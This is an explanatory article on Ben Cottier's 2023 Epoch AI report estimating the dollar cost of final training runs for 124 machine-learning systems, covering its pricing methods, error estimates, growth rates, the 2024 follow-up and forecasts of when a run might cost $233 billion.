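# Ben Cottier's 2023 Epoch report on the dollar cost of training AI systems

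## What the report set out to measure

The training cost of an AI system is the money spent on the computing that produces it. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), Ben Cottier estimated this cost for 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published the report on 31 January 2023. Cottier wanted to know how fast the cost was growing, whether the growth was steady, slowing or speeding up, and which training runs had cost the most so far. He also aimed to try more than one method of estimation, because even less is publicly known about what developers spend than about how much computation they use.

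Researchers measure training computation in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Developers train most large systems on GPUs (graphics processing units), which also draw the graphics in video games, or on TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designed for machine learning. The final training run is the one that produces the released system, and it doesn't include the trials and failures that came before it.

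Cottier's fitted trend starts at two cents in 2009, while his estimate for the most expensive system, Google's 2022 language model Minerva, is above $3 million. Growth over such a wide range is easiest to express in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.5 OOMs per year means the cost multiplies by about 3.2 each year and by ten every two years.

Most of the estimates have a 90% confidence interval, which shows how far off the number might be. For the growth rates, Cottier randomly resampled the dataset 1,000 times, fitted a trend to each sample, and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the slopes. For estimates based on judgement, the interval is the range Cottier thought was 90% likely to contain the true value.

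### Why dollars and not FLOP

FLOP are the better unit for some purposes, such as measuring how efficiently a system learns by comparing its performance with the computation it took. But the price of a FLOP changes over time. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that the GPU speed a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years. A developer who uses twice as much computation as a rival did 2.5 years earlier may therefore have spent no more money, so the system that took the most computation to train was not necessarily the most expensive.

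The computation used to train AI systems grew much faster than chips got cheaper. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues built a database of training computation going back to the 1950s. They found, in Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), that it doubled about every 20 months before the rise of deep learning and has doubled about every six months since roughly 2010. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the later growth. The rest came from bigger budgets, which depend on what a company can afford and what it expects to get back. Cottier therefore wanted the figure in dollars, to help estimate how long the growth can go on and which companies or governments could pay for the most advanced systems, and so who is likely to build them first.

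Spending also goes directly into forecasts of advanced AI. The best-known example when Cottier wrote was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The second half of the model, as Epoch AI explained in a 2022 guide to it, concerns the year in which someone could afford that much computation. The answer depends on how quickly algorithms improve (which lowers the requirement), how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how much a developer is willing to spend. The last two combine in a simple product:

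computation = dollars × FLOP per dollar

An assumption about budgets can move a forecast of transformative AI by decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformative system needs 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Cottier's figures, a dollar of hardware in 2017 bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training, so a $1 million run would provide 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of what the system needs. A developer could spend $1 billion right away, or keep its budget at $1 million and wait for computation to become a thousand times cheaper. At the historical pace of a factor of ten every 8.17 years, the wait would be about 24.5 years.

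### The data

Cottier took the amounts of computation from Sevilla and colleagues' database of "milestone" systems, as it stood on 20 August 2022. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable in at least one way: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or deployment in a notable setting. Because citations take time to build up, Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement for systems from 2020 onward.

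The computation figures are themselves estimates. According to Epoch AI, the researchers either calculated the number of operations from a system's design and training schedule or estimated it from the training time and the speed of the chips. The second method required them to assume what fraction of the chips' top speed the training achieved, and sometimes to guess which chip the developer had used. Sevilla and colleagues treated the results as accurate to within a factor of two.

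Cottier kept the 124 systems in this database that had a computation estimate and appeared after 2006, roughly when the price data begin. The earliest is a 2009 experiment in training neural networks on graphics chips, and the latest are from the summer of 2022. Sevilla and colleagues had dropped a few systems with unusually little computation as outliers, but Cottier saw no strong enough reason to exclude them and kept them.

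The prices come from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, who collected data on 470 GPU models from 2006 to 2021 and adjusted the prices for inflation, so Cottier's costs are in 2020 dollars. The price data cover only GPUs, but developers trained at least 25 of the 124 systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model PaLM, on Google's TPUs. For these systems, the estimate is what the same computation would have cost on typical GPUs of the time.

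A trend through all 124 systems describes the average notable system. The most expensive runs are far above that trend (PaLM by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50 times), which is one reason Cottier also analysed a smaller set of large-scale systems separately. The data also leave out runs that companies never disclosed, though Cottier thought it more than 70% likely that Minerva was the most expensive run of 2022 even counting those.

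### What the cost figure leaves out

Cottier's estimates cover the computing for the final training run only. They exclude:

- computing for experiments and failed runs
- computing to collect and prepare the training data
- the pay of the researchers and engineers
- upkeep of hardware and software, and operational support such as hiring and management
- fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use
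- inference, the computing that a finished model needs each time someone uses it

The report covers only the final training run, mainly because researchers generally do not publish how much computation they spent on anything else. Epoch AI made this point about the underlying database.

Cottier's dollar figures leave out large costs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's guess that a big training project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, could cost about 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final run. On that guess, a project with a $3 million final run would cost about $6 million to $30 million in total. Cottier's figures are therefore suitable for comparing training runs with each other, but not with a company's whole AI budget.

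### Two earlier forecasts

Two groups had already put dollar figures on future training runs, and Cottier compared the new estimates with both.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This required the top cost to double about every six months from 2020, a thousandfold rise in five years. She thought this plausible because it matched the recent pace as she understood it, because companies such as Google had the money, and because excitement about deep learning was high enough that promising research alone could justify runs costing a few hundred million dollars. She expected spending beyond $1 billion to be harder to justify, even for rich laboratories.

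For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from 2040. The largest technology companies held roughly $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, and their market values were about ten times that. If such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently attractive project, it would have another $100 billion to $500 billion. After the project's other expenses, about $100 billion would be left for the final training run. Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is a hundredfold rise in 15 years, which Cotra rounded to a doubling every two years, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude per year. She capped spending throughout at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as precedents.

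These numbers were rough, and Ajeya Cotra told readers that the quantitative estimates in the draft were "very much in flux". In 2022 she added that a downturn in technology stocks had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seem a little less likely. Hadshar reports that superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) expected far less, giving a median of $35 million for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 in a tournament held from June to October 2022. Cotra's assumptions about money have since held up fairly well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that she was "pretty close" on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar, and that the model's large error was in how fast algorithms would improve.

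The other forecast, from Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), was much steeper. It started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the computation used to train the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lohn and Musser, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to know how long anyone could afford that growth. They priced computation at Google Cloud's rental rates for its TPUs, which came to about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a full day. The OpenAI trend implied that by the end of 2021 the largest system would take just over one million petaFLOPS-days to train, at a cost of more than $450 million.

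From there, if the price of computation stays constant, the projected cost reaches $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility (a US laser-fusion laboratory), in October 2022 and exceeds US GDP in June 2026. Even if the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would do so in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not broken already.

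Cottier restated Lohn and Musser's projection as a growth rate. Training computation that doubles every 3.4 months grows by about 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. In their central case, computation per dollar doubles every four years, which subtracts 0.08 OOMs per year. The cost therefore grows by about 1.0 OOM, or tenfold, each year, roughly twice the rate Cottier found in the historical data. Part of the gap comes from the OpenAI analysis, which had only about 15 data points. Sevilla and colleagues had used about ten times as many and found a slower doubling time of about six months.

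Cottier also rejected the CSET report's starting cost of $450 million for 2021. The report came out in January 2022, and by then almost certainly no known, published system had cost anything like that much to train. Cottier estimated that Megatron-Turing NLG, a very large language model from late 2021, had cost $2 million to $3 million, and was 70% confident that the most expensive run of that year had cost less than $45 million. I think the evidence in the CSET report also suggests that its starting cost was too high.

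Lohn and Musser noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend predicted 20,000. They also calculated that a planned model with a trillion parameters would have been a year behind the trend if it had appeared in October 2021. The $450 million figure came from a trend line that, by their own account, real systems had probably already fallen below. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described the same slowdown, with computation for the largest models growing more slowly since the start of the decade.

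When Cottier raised the point by email, the CSET authors replied that they had meant the figure mainly to show that the recent growth could not last, and less as an accurate estimate of the highest cost in 2021. They added that their conclusion does not depend much on the starting cost. They are right, since at tenfold growth per year, starting a hundred times lower, at $4.5 million, delays the point where the cost reaches US GDP by just two years. The growth rate matters far more. The cost rises by five orders of magnitude by about 2027 at Lohn and Musser's rate, but not until 2032 at the rate Cottier measured.

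## How computation was turned into dollars

Cottier charged each training run for the part of the hardware's working life that it used up. If a developer buys a GPU, keeps it busy for two years and then replaces it, a run that occupies the GPU for one month should bear 1/24 of the purchase price. That share is the run's amortized hardware cost. The simplest way to calculate it is:

cost = number of chips × price per chip × (training time ÷ replacement time)

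Developers often don't disclose how many chips they used or for how long, but researchers can usually estimate the training computation. This equals the number of chips, times the training time, times the speed each chip achieved. Substituting it into the first equation gives the formula that Cottier used in the Epoch AI report:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (price-performance × utilization rate × hardware replacement time)

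Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its price, in FLOP/s per dollar. The utilization rate is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves. Multiplying these two by the replacement time in seconds gives the amount of training computation that one dollar buys. In 2017 a dollar bought about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of peak speed. At 35% utilization for two years (63 million seconds), that provides the 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar mentioned earlier.

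Cottier assumed 35% utilization for every system and that hardware is replaced after two years. The 35% is the midpoint between the rates recommended in an earlier guide for large language models (30%) and for other systems (40%). The two years came from Cotra's biological anchors report. Cost is inversely proportional to both numbers, so assuming that hardware lasts four years would halve every estimate. Changing either number affects the growth rate much less, because all the estimates change by the same factor. The formula also assumes continuous use, so it leaves out the cost of chips that sit idle between runs.

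### Two ways to price the hardware

For Method 1, Cottier took price-performance from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend for all GPUs at each system's publication date. This works for all 124 systems because it doesn't require knowing which chip the developer used. But the method is unrealistic because developers buy their chips months or years before they publish, and they must choose from the products on sale, which may be better or worse than the trend.

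Method 2 uses the peak speed and price of the actual chip used to train each system. Cottier found specific hardware information for 78 systems, and the Method 2 sample consists of the 48 that used GPUs from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips. NVIDIA doesn't publish prices for its data-center GPUs, so Cottier collected them from press releases, news articles and expert estimates, and used the credible price closest to each chip's release date.

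Method 2's estimates are about twice as high as Method 1's on average, because data-center GPUs offered on average about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the trend. NVIDIA's consumer GPUs, which are made for gamers, matched the trend. The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference, since Method 1's estimates were still about half as high when Cottier applied it to the same 48 systems.

Cottier suggested that NVIDIA charges a large premium for data-center chips, perhaps partly to start negotiations with big customers from a high price. Data-center chips also exchange data with each other faster, which matters when a developer splits one model across many of them, but FLOP/s per dollar doesn't measure that speed. Cottier considered Method 2 more accurate for individual systems and Method 1, which uses more data, more reliable for the growth rate.

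### GPT-3 as a worked example

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, a data-center GPU, using about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier priced a V100 at $9,030, or $0.52 an hour over two years. The chip's peak speed is 112 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), and 35% of that is about 39 TFLOP/s. At this speed, training GPT-3 takes about 2.2 million GPU-hours, which cost $1.1 million, compared with $700,000 under Method 1.

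A widely quoted estimate is four times higher. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculated that training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single V100 and cost $4.6 million. Li worked for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, and used its price of $1.50 an hour, which is 2.9 times Cottier's hourly cost. Li also assumed a speed of 28 TFLOP/s, or 25% of the peak, which requires 1.4 times as many hours. Multiplying 2.9 by 1.4 gives the fourfold gap.

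Li's figure for speed was closer to the truth. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) used OpenAI's own measurement of V100 performance, about 25 TFLOP/s. At that speed, Cottier's formula gives a cost of about $1.8 million for GPT-3.

Cottier described the $1.50 as an on-demand rate, the price for renting by the hour with no commitment, but Li described it as the lowest price he could find for a three-year reservation. If Li is right, the $4.6 million already includes the discount for a long rental. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, so the purchase price of the chips may be a poor guide to what OpenAI paid.

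### Hardware prices and cloud prices

A cloud price is what a customer pays per hour to rent a chip. It covers electricity and maintenance as well as the chip, so the calculation needs only the number of chip-hours and the rate. But it also includes the provider's profit, so Cottier treated cloud prices, especially on-demand ones, as an upper bound on what training cost the developer. They appear only in other people's estimates, which Cottier used to check the report's own.

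PaLM is a good test because Google trained it in its own data center in Oklahoma. Method 1 gives $3.2 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing, had made three estimates of what the same run would cost someone outside Google:

- $17 million, from the number of chip-hours and Google's rental price for its TPUs
- $23.1 million, from the amount of computation and the same kind of rental price
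- $9.2 million, from Lambda's price for an NVIDIA A100, a newer data-center GPU than the V100

In August 2022, Google Cloud discounted the relevant TPU by 37% for customers who committed to one year and by 55% for those who committed to three. Google presumably still made a profit at the lower price, so Cottier argued that its own cost must be at least 55% below the on-demand rate. A 55% discount cuts the $23.1 million estimate to $10.4 million, which is still more than three times the $3.2 million from Method 1. The discounts therefore show that on-demand prices are too high for a company with its own chips, without confirming the Method 1 estimate.

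Method 1 puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, at $1.5 million, while a widely quoted estimate is $35 million. The higher figure comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that calculated the cost from the number of games the program played against itself. In the longer of two experiments, the program played 29 million games in 40 days. At about 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move, this would have required about 1,400 machines running continuously, each with four TPUs. The post priced every TPU at Google's rental rate of $6.50 an hour, which its author said probably included a healthy margin.

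A bigger problem with that rate is that $6.50 rented a "Cloud TPU" containing four chips, according to the Google announcement quoted in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*. The four TPUs in each AlphaGo Zero machine seem to have been single chips. If so, each should be priced at a quarter of the rate, which lowers the estimate from $35 million to about $9 million.

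Cottier gave more weight to a 2017 *Wired* article, in which DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, put the hardware used to develop AlphaGo Zero at up to $35 million. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* gives Hassabis's estimate as $25 million. Both figures appear to be acquisition costs, the full up-front price of the hardware used to train a system. Cottier guessed that the chips had done about as much other work as they did for AlphaGo Zero, so he attributed half of the $35 million to AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that $1.5 million was probably too low.

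I think this concedes too much. Forty days is 5.5% of two years, so under Cottier's own rule the run's share of a $25 million to $35 million purchase should be $1.4 million to $1.9 million, which is very close to Method 1's estimate. The $17 million figure would make sense only if the chips were used for little else, or if it also covered AlphaGo Zero's earlier experiments, which the report excludes.

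### How far off the estimates might be

Cottier listed every source of error that came to mind and guessed the size of each, taking Method 2 as the starting point.

Two of the assumptions make the cost estimates too high. The first is that buyers paid the reported price, when large buyers probably negotiate discounts. Cottier assumed a 50% discount for the 77% of systems with industry involvement, which lowers the average cost by 39%. The second is that chips kept their early prices, when they get cheaper after release. At the long-run trend, prices would fall 43% in two years, but the prices of six NVIDIA data-center GPUs had fallen by only 7% on average, so Cottier used the midpoint, 25%. Together, the two corrections reduce the estimates to 46% of their original value (0.61 × 0.75).

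Other errors make the estimates too low:

| What Method 2 leaves out | Cottier's guess | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of cloud providers | One system in five was trained on rented chips, at three times the cost | 1.4× |
| Electricity | 20% of the hardware cost | 1.2× |
| Other data-center hardware, such as switches and cables | 20% of the hardware cost | 1.2× |

These factors multiply to 2.0. The electricity figure is based on GPT-3, whose training used 1,287 megawatt-hours according to Patterson and colleagues. At the average US price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost about $167,000, which is 15% of the Method 2 estimate and 24% of the Method 1 estimate.

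Since 0.46 × 2.0 is about 0.9, the errors nearly cancel. This surprised Cottier, who said the guesses had not been adjusted to produce it. Method 2 is therefore about right on average, with a 90% confidence interval for any one system of 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. The interval allows for utilization from 10% to 60%, replacement after one to four years, and a factor of two either way in both the price and the amount of computation.

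In Cottier's final view, true costs are twice the Method 2 estimates, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 10 times those estimates. He doubled them to account for higher estimates from other sources, but the calculation has little support. He divided the discounted $10.4 million for PaLM by twice the Method 1 figure (because Method 2 is usually twice as high), got about 1.6 and rounded up to 2. The adjustment for the whole dataset therefore depends on one system, which Google trained on TPUs and which isn't in the Method 2 sample. For GPT-3, the final view implies a cost of about $2.2 million, with an interval of about $0.4 million to $11 million.

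### How the 2024 paper rebuilt the method

The follow-up, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), replaced many of these guesses with data. It estimated costs for frontier models, defined as models among the ten with the most training computation when they were released. The current version covers 41 models and gives 90% intervals. The first version, summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered up to 45 and gave 95% intervals, so some figures differ.

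The calculation starts with the acquisition cost per chip:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, such as its processors and memory, and the manufacturer's markup. It is an average for three NVIDIA chips, based on the price of a complete eight-GPU server compared with that of eight separate GPUs. The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers, which accounts for about 19% of the cost of a cluster. Together, the two factors double the price of the bare chip. In 2023 Cottier allowed only 20% for other hardware and wrote that a much larger share would be surprising. Putting the combined factor into the 2023 error estimate raises the overall correction from 0.9 to about 1.6, close to the doubling that Cottier had adopted for other reasons.

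The paper also dropped the fixed two-year life. Hardware now loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, the rate at which newer GPUs improve in price-performance, so after one year it is worth 72% of what it cost. A training run bears the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly loss of value implied by the 0.14 rate (0.14 × ln 10).

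These two changes have opposite effects on the cost. Under the 2023 method, each year of use cost half the price of the bare chip. Under the 2024 method, a year of use costs 2.02 × 0.72 × 0.32, or about 47%, of the original chip price if the chip is a year old when training starts. The hourly cost therefore hardly changes in this case, although the new figure includes the server and the network.

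Cottier and colleagues now count electricity as a separate item. They calculated its cost from the hardware's power rating, the average share of that power the hardware draws (75% for GPUs and 43% for TPUs), the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial price of electricity. Electricity averages 9% of the total cost of hardware and energy.

Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they have no market price. The 2023 report treated them as typical GPUs. For the new paper, the researchers made a low estimate from the manufacturing cost of an NVIDIA chip and a high one from the price of GPUs with similar performance. For the TPU v4, the chip used for PaLM, the estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100. They took the geometric mean, which is about $5,000 for every version of the TPU. The AlphaGo Zero figures are roughly consistent with this, since $25 million to $35 million spread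 over about 5,700 chips is $4,400 to $6,200 each.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from cloud prices, which the 2023 report had not done. They multiplied each model's chip-hours by the price of renting the same hardware from the provider the developer most likely used. Because quotes they requested from providers were often well below the public prices, they normally used the rate for a three-year commitment. The results were still, on average, about twice the amortized cost of hardware and energy. They prefer the amortized figures for frontier models because most developers of those models own their chips or have private rental deals.

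The cloud estimates first appeared in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field, and people often quote them without saying that they are for rented hardware. The choice between cloud and amortized costs matters most for models trained on TPUs. Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* lists a cloud cost of $12.4 million for PaLM, while a later table from Epoch AI gives an amortized cost of $3 million, almost the same as Cottier's $3.2 million in 2023. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA trained on GPUs, the cloud cost is $6.4 million and the amortized cost is $4 million, compared with the earlier Method 2 estimate of $3.0 million.

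Very few developers have published figures that can test either approach, but two models allow a comparison. The project behind BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, cost about €3 million. The final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million, and the cloud estimate was $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The amortized estimate was $0.7 million, and the cloud estimate was $1.5 million. The amortized estimate was too low for both models, but two models are too few to establish a general bias.

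More detail has not made the individual estimates much more certain. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for the amortized cost is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. For TPUs, it is 0.2 to 5 times. Acquisition costs are easier to estimate because they don't depend on how long the training took or how fast the hardware lost value. For GPUs, they can be estimated to within a factor of two. Acquisition costs are 10 to 100 times larger than amortized costs, since a typical run lasts only about a month.

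For four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues added staff pay and the cost of computing for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning to the cost of the final run. They assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. OPT-175B's developers had put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and the BLOOM project had spent about 63% of its computation on smaller models. The hardware cost of developing GPT-3 comes to $4 million. Dividing by 2.2 gives about $1.8 million for the final run, compared with $1.1 million under Method 2.

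## Growth rates and the forecasts built on them

### How Cottier fitted the trend

If a cost multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises along a straight line. Cottier therefore fitted a line to the logarithms of the estimated costs, a method called log-linear regression:

log₁₀(cost) = a + b × publication date

The slope *b* is the growth rate in OOMs per year, and 10ᵇ is the factor by which the cost multiplies each year.

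The growth rate in the Epoch AI report is the average slope across 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with repeats allowed. The 90% intervals come from the same samples.

In each resampled dataset, Cottier also multiplied every system's estimated computation by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates. This moved the ends of the interval by 0.01 at most, because independent errors largely cancel out across many systems. Only an error that grew or shrank over time would change the line's slope, for example if developers had steadily improved their utilization rate while Cottier assumed a constant 35%.

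| Systems | Pricing | Number of systems | OOMs per year (90% interval) | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Method 1 (average GPU trend) | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 3.2× |
| All | Method 2 (actual NVIDIA GPU) | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2.8× |
| All | Combined | n/a | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 3.1× |
| Large-scale | Method 1 | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6× |
| Large-scale | Method 2 | 6 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6× |

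The cost doubles about every seven months at the combined rate and every 18 months at the large-scale rate. The combined rate is a weighted mixture of the results from the two methods, not a new fit. When Cottier applied Method 1 to the 48 systems in the Method 2 sample, it also gave 0.44, so the two methods' results differ only because of their samples.

### Computation growth minus price-performance growth

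The Method 1 result follows almost directly from two older trends. Cost is computation divided by FLOP per dollar, so its growth in OOMs is the growth of computation minus the growth of FLOP per dollar. The assumed utilization rate and replacement time are constants, so they don't affect this growth.

Sevilla and colleagues, in the Epoch AI study of computation, found that training computation doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, a growth rate of 0.65 OOMs per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a growth rate of 0.12 OOMs per year for computing speed per dollar. Subtracting the two implies that spending grew by 0.53 OOMs per year, and Cottier attributed the small gap between this and his estimate of 0.51 to differences in the data. Cheaper chips therefore account for a little under a fifth of the growth in computation (0.12 out of 0.65).

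The choice of price-performance trend affects the growth in cost much less than an error in the computation trend would. Price-performance grew by 0.146 OOMs per year for GPUs common in machine learning and by 0.102 for the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar each month. Using either figure would change the growth in cost by only about 0.02 OOMs per year.

### How much the dates matter

Cottier repeated the regression for different periods. With Method 1, the growth rate stayed between 0.44 and 0.58:

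| Period | Number of systems | OOMs per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) |
| 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) |
| 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80) |

Cottier chose the last period to exclude all the versions of AlphaGo, each of which had set a cost record. Starting after them raises the growth rate from 0.44 to 0.58, but it also excludes other systems from 2015 to 2017.

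The results don't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, since the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals are also about three times as wide for the later periods as for the whole dataset. Cottier thought this was because costs varied more after 2015. A shorter span of years also makes any slope less certain.

Method 2 was much less stable. It gave 0.84 for the years before September 2015 and 0.35 for the years after, and the 90% intervals don't overlap. But the earlier figure comes from only nine systems, and Cottier gave it little weight.

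### The large-scale rate

The growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year is the weakest of the main results, and the long-range forecasts depend heavily on it. It describes systems that used an unusually large amount of computation for their time, which seem the best guide to the cost of the most advanced AI. But the way researchers selected these systems affects the rate.

Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale systems by eye from a plot, then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. A system qualified if the logarithm of its computation was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular systems. Cottier added five newer systems, also by eye: Chinchilla, PaLM, OPT-175B, Parti and Minerva.

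A few very expensive early systems flatten the trend. By Method 1, AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in October 2017, about 5,000 times (3.7 OOMs) the cost predicted by the trend for all systems. No system in the dataset cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG ($2.1 million) four years later. Between AlphaGo Zero and Minerva, the record cost grew by only 0.07 OOMs per year.

Sevilla and colleagues saw the same effect in computation. From 2015 to 2022, the record amount doubled about once a year if they included AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. Without those two, it doubled roughly every seven months, about as fast as from 2010 to 2015. They also warned that the slower growth of large-scale systems might be noise.

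Method 2 gives the same rate of 0.2, which is only weak support. Its six large-scale systems don't include AlphaGo, but the first is GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016 that was itself 3.1 OOMs above the trend. Cottier advised against relying on this result.

The large-scale rate also can't stay below the overall rate for long. In mid-2022, the fitted cost was about $80,000 for an average system and $1 million for a large-scale one. If the average cost grows by 0.51 OOMs per year and the large-scale cost by 0.2, they will be equal around the start of 2026. Cottier's projections for the beginning of 2030 are $500 million for an average system and $80 million for a large-scale one, which contradicts the premise that large-scale systems cost more.

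Cottier acknowledged that outliers affected the result and that the two trends could not both continue. He still thought the evidence was strong enough to show that the highest costs were growing significantly more slowly than costs in general. Epoch AI's later *Training compute of frontier AI models* partly supports him. It found that frontier compute growth had slowed to 4.2 times per year after 2018, even with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded. But that is 0.62 OOMs per year, and subtracting 0.12 for cheaper chips leaves cost growth of about 0.5, close to the 2023 rate for all systems and far above 0.2.

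### The top-ten rule of 2024

In the follow-up paper, Cottier and colleagues replaced the large-scale category with their simpler top-ten rule for frontier models, which they applied to releases from October 2015 to the end of 2023. They left out fine-tuned versions of models already on the list to avoid counting the same cost twice.

A top-ten list depends less on the rest of the dataset than a threshold based on distance from the average trend, which moves whenever researchers add ordinary systems. The list changes only if a frontier model is missing. Cottier and colleagues also tested a rule based on distance from the computation trend. It excluded many earlier models and gave a flatter cost trend than the other rules. The 2023 report used a similar rule for its large-scale category, so that category's low growth rate was probably due in part to the selection.

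| Cost estimate | Number of models | Multiple per year (90% interval) | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× (2.0× to 2.9×) | 0.38 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0× (2.4× to 3.7×) | 0.47 |
| Cloud prices | 36 | 2.5× (2.1× to 3.1×) | 0.40 |

The first version of the paper by Cottier and colleagues gave slightly different rates: 2.4× for hardware and energy, 2.9× without TPUs and 2.6× with cloud prices. People quote both sets of numbers.

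The main growth rate is almost the same whether the list contains the top three, five or 20 models, and whether hardware loses value faster or slower. Costs based on cloud prices are about twice as high but grow at almost the same rate, because a constant markup doesn't affect the growth rate.

Leaving out TPUs makes the trend steeper, and Cottier found the difference statistically significant. He had to estimate what TPUs cost Google, so the growth rate without them is based on better price data, but it comes from only 22 models and ignores one of the largest developers. Excluding TPUs also removes AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of its time, which may partly explain the steeper trend.

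### When a training run would cost $233 billion

Cottier used the 2023 growth rates to estimate when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. He took the 1% limit from Cotra but kept the dollar amount fixed, while her limit rises with GDP. The formula is:

year = starting year + (log₁₀ of the limit − log₁₀ of the starting cost) ÷ growth rate

Minerva's estimated cost of $3.27 million is 10^6.51 dollars, and the limit is 10^11.37. The difference is 4.86 OOMs. At 0.49 OOMs per year, this takes 9.9 years from mid-2022, so the cost reaches the limit in 2032. The Epoch AI report gives four dates:

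| Basis | Starting cost | OOMs per year | Year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend for all systems | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | 2032 (2031 to 2036) |
| Large-scale trend | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.2 | 2047 (2035 to 2071) |
| Cottier's independent impression | $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 (2032 to 2065) |
| Cottier's all-things-considered view | $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

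The first two forecasts simply extrapolate from past growth. The 2047 date is less reliable than it looks, because the large-scale growth rate was about 0.25 before rounding, which would give 2042, five years earlier.

The other two dates depend on judgement. Cottier's independent impression reflects his own reading of the evidence, while his all-things-considered view gives more weight to what other people thought.

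Cottier began with a mixture of the large-scale and overall growth rates, which came to 0.39 OOMs per year. At that pace, spending would reach about $200 billion in 2035. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $258 billion in 2021, and Cottier put the chance of anyone spending $200 billion on one run by 2035 at more than 10% but no more than 50%. The growth rate therefore had to be below 0.4. He also lowered it because Cotra expected a slowdown after 2025 and Lohn and Musser argued that recent growth couldn't last.

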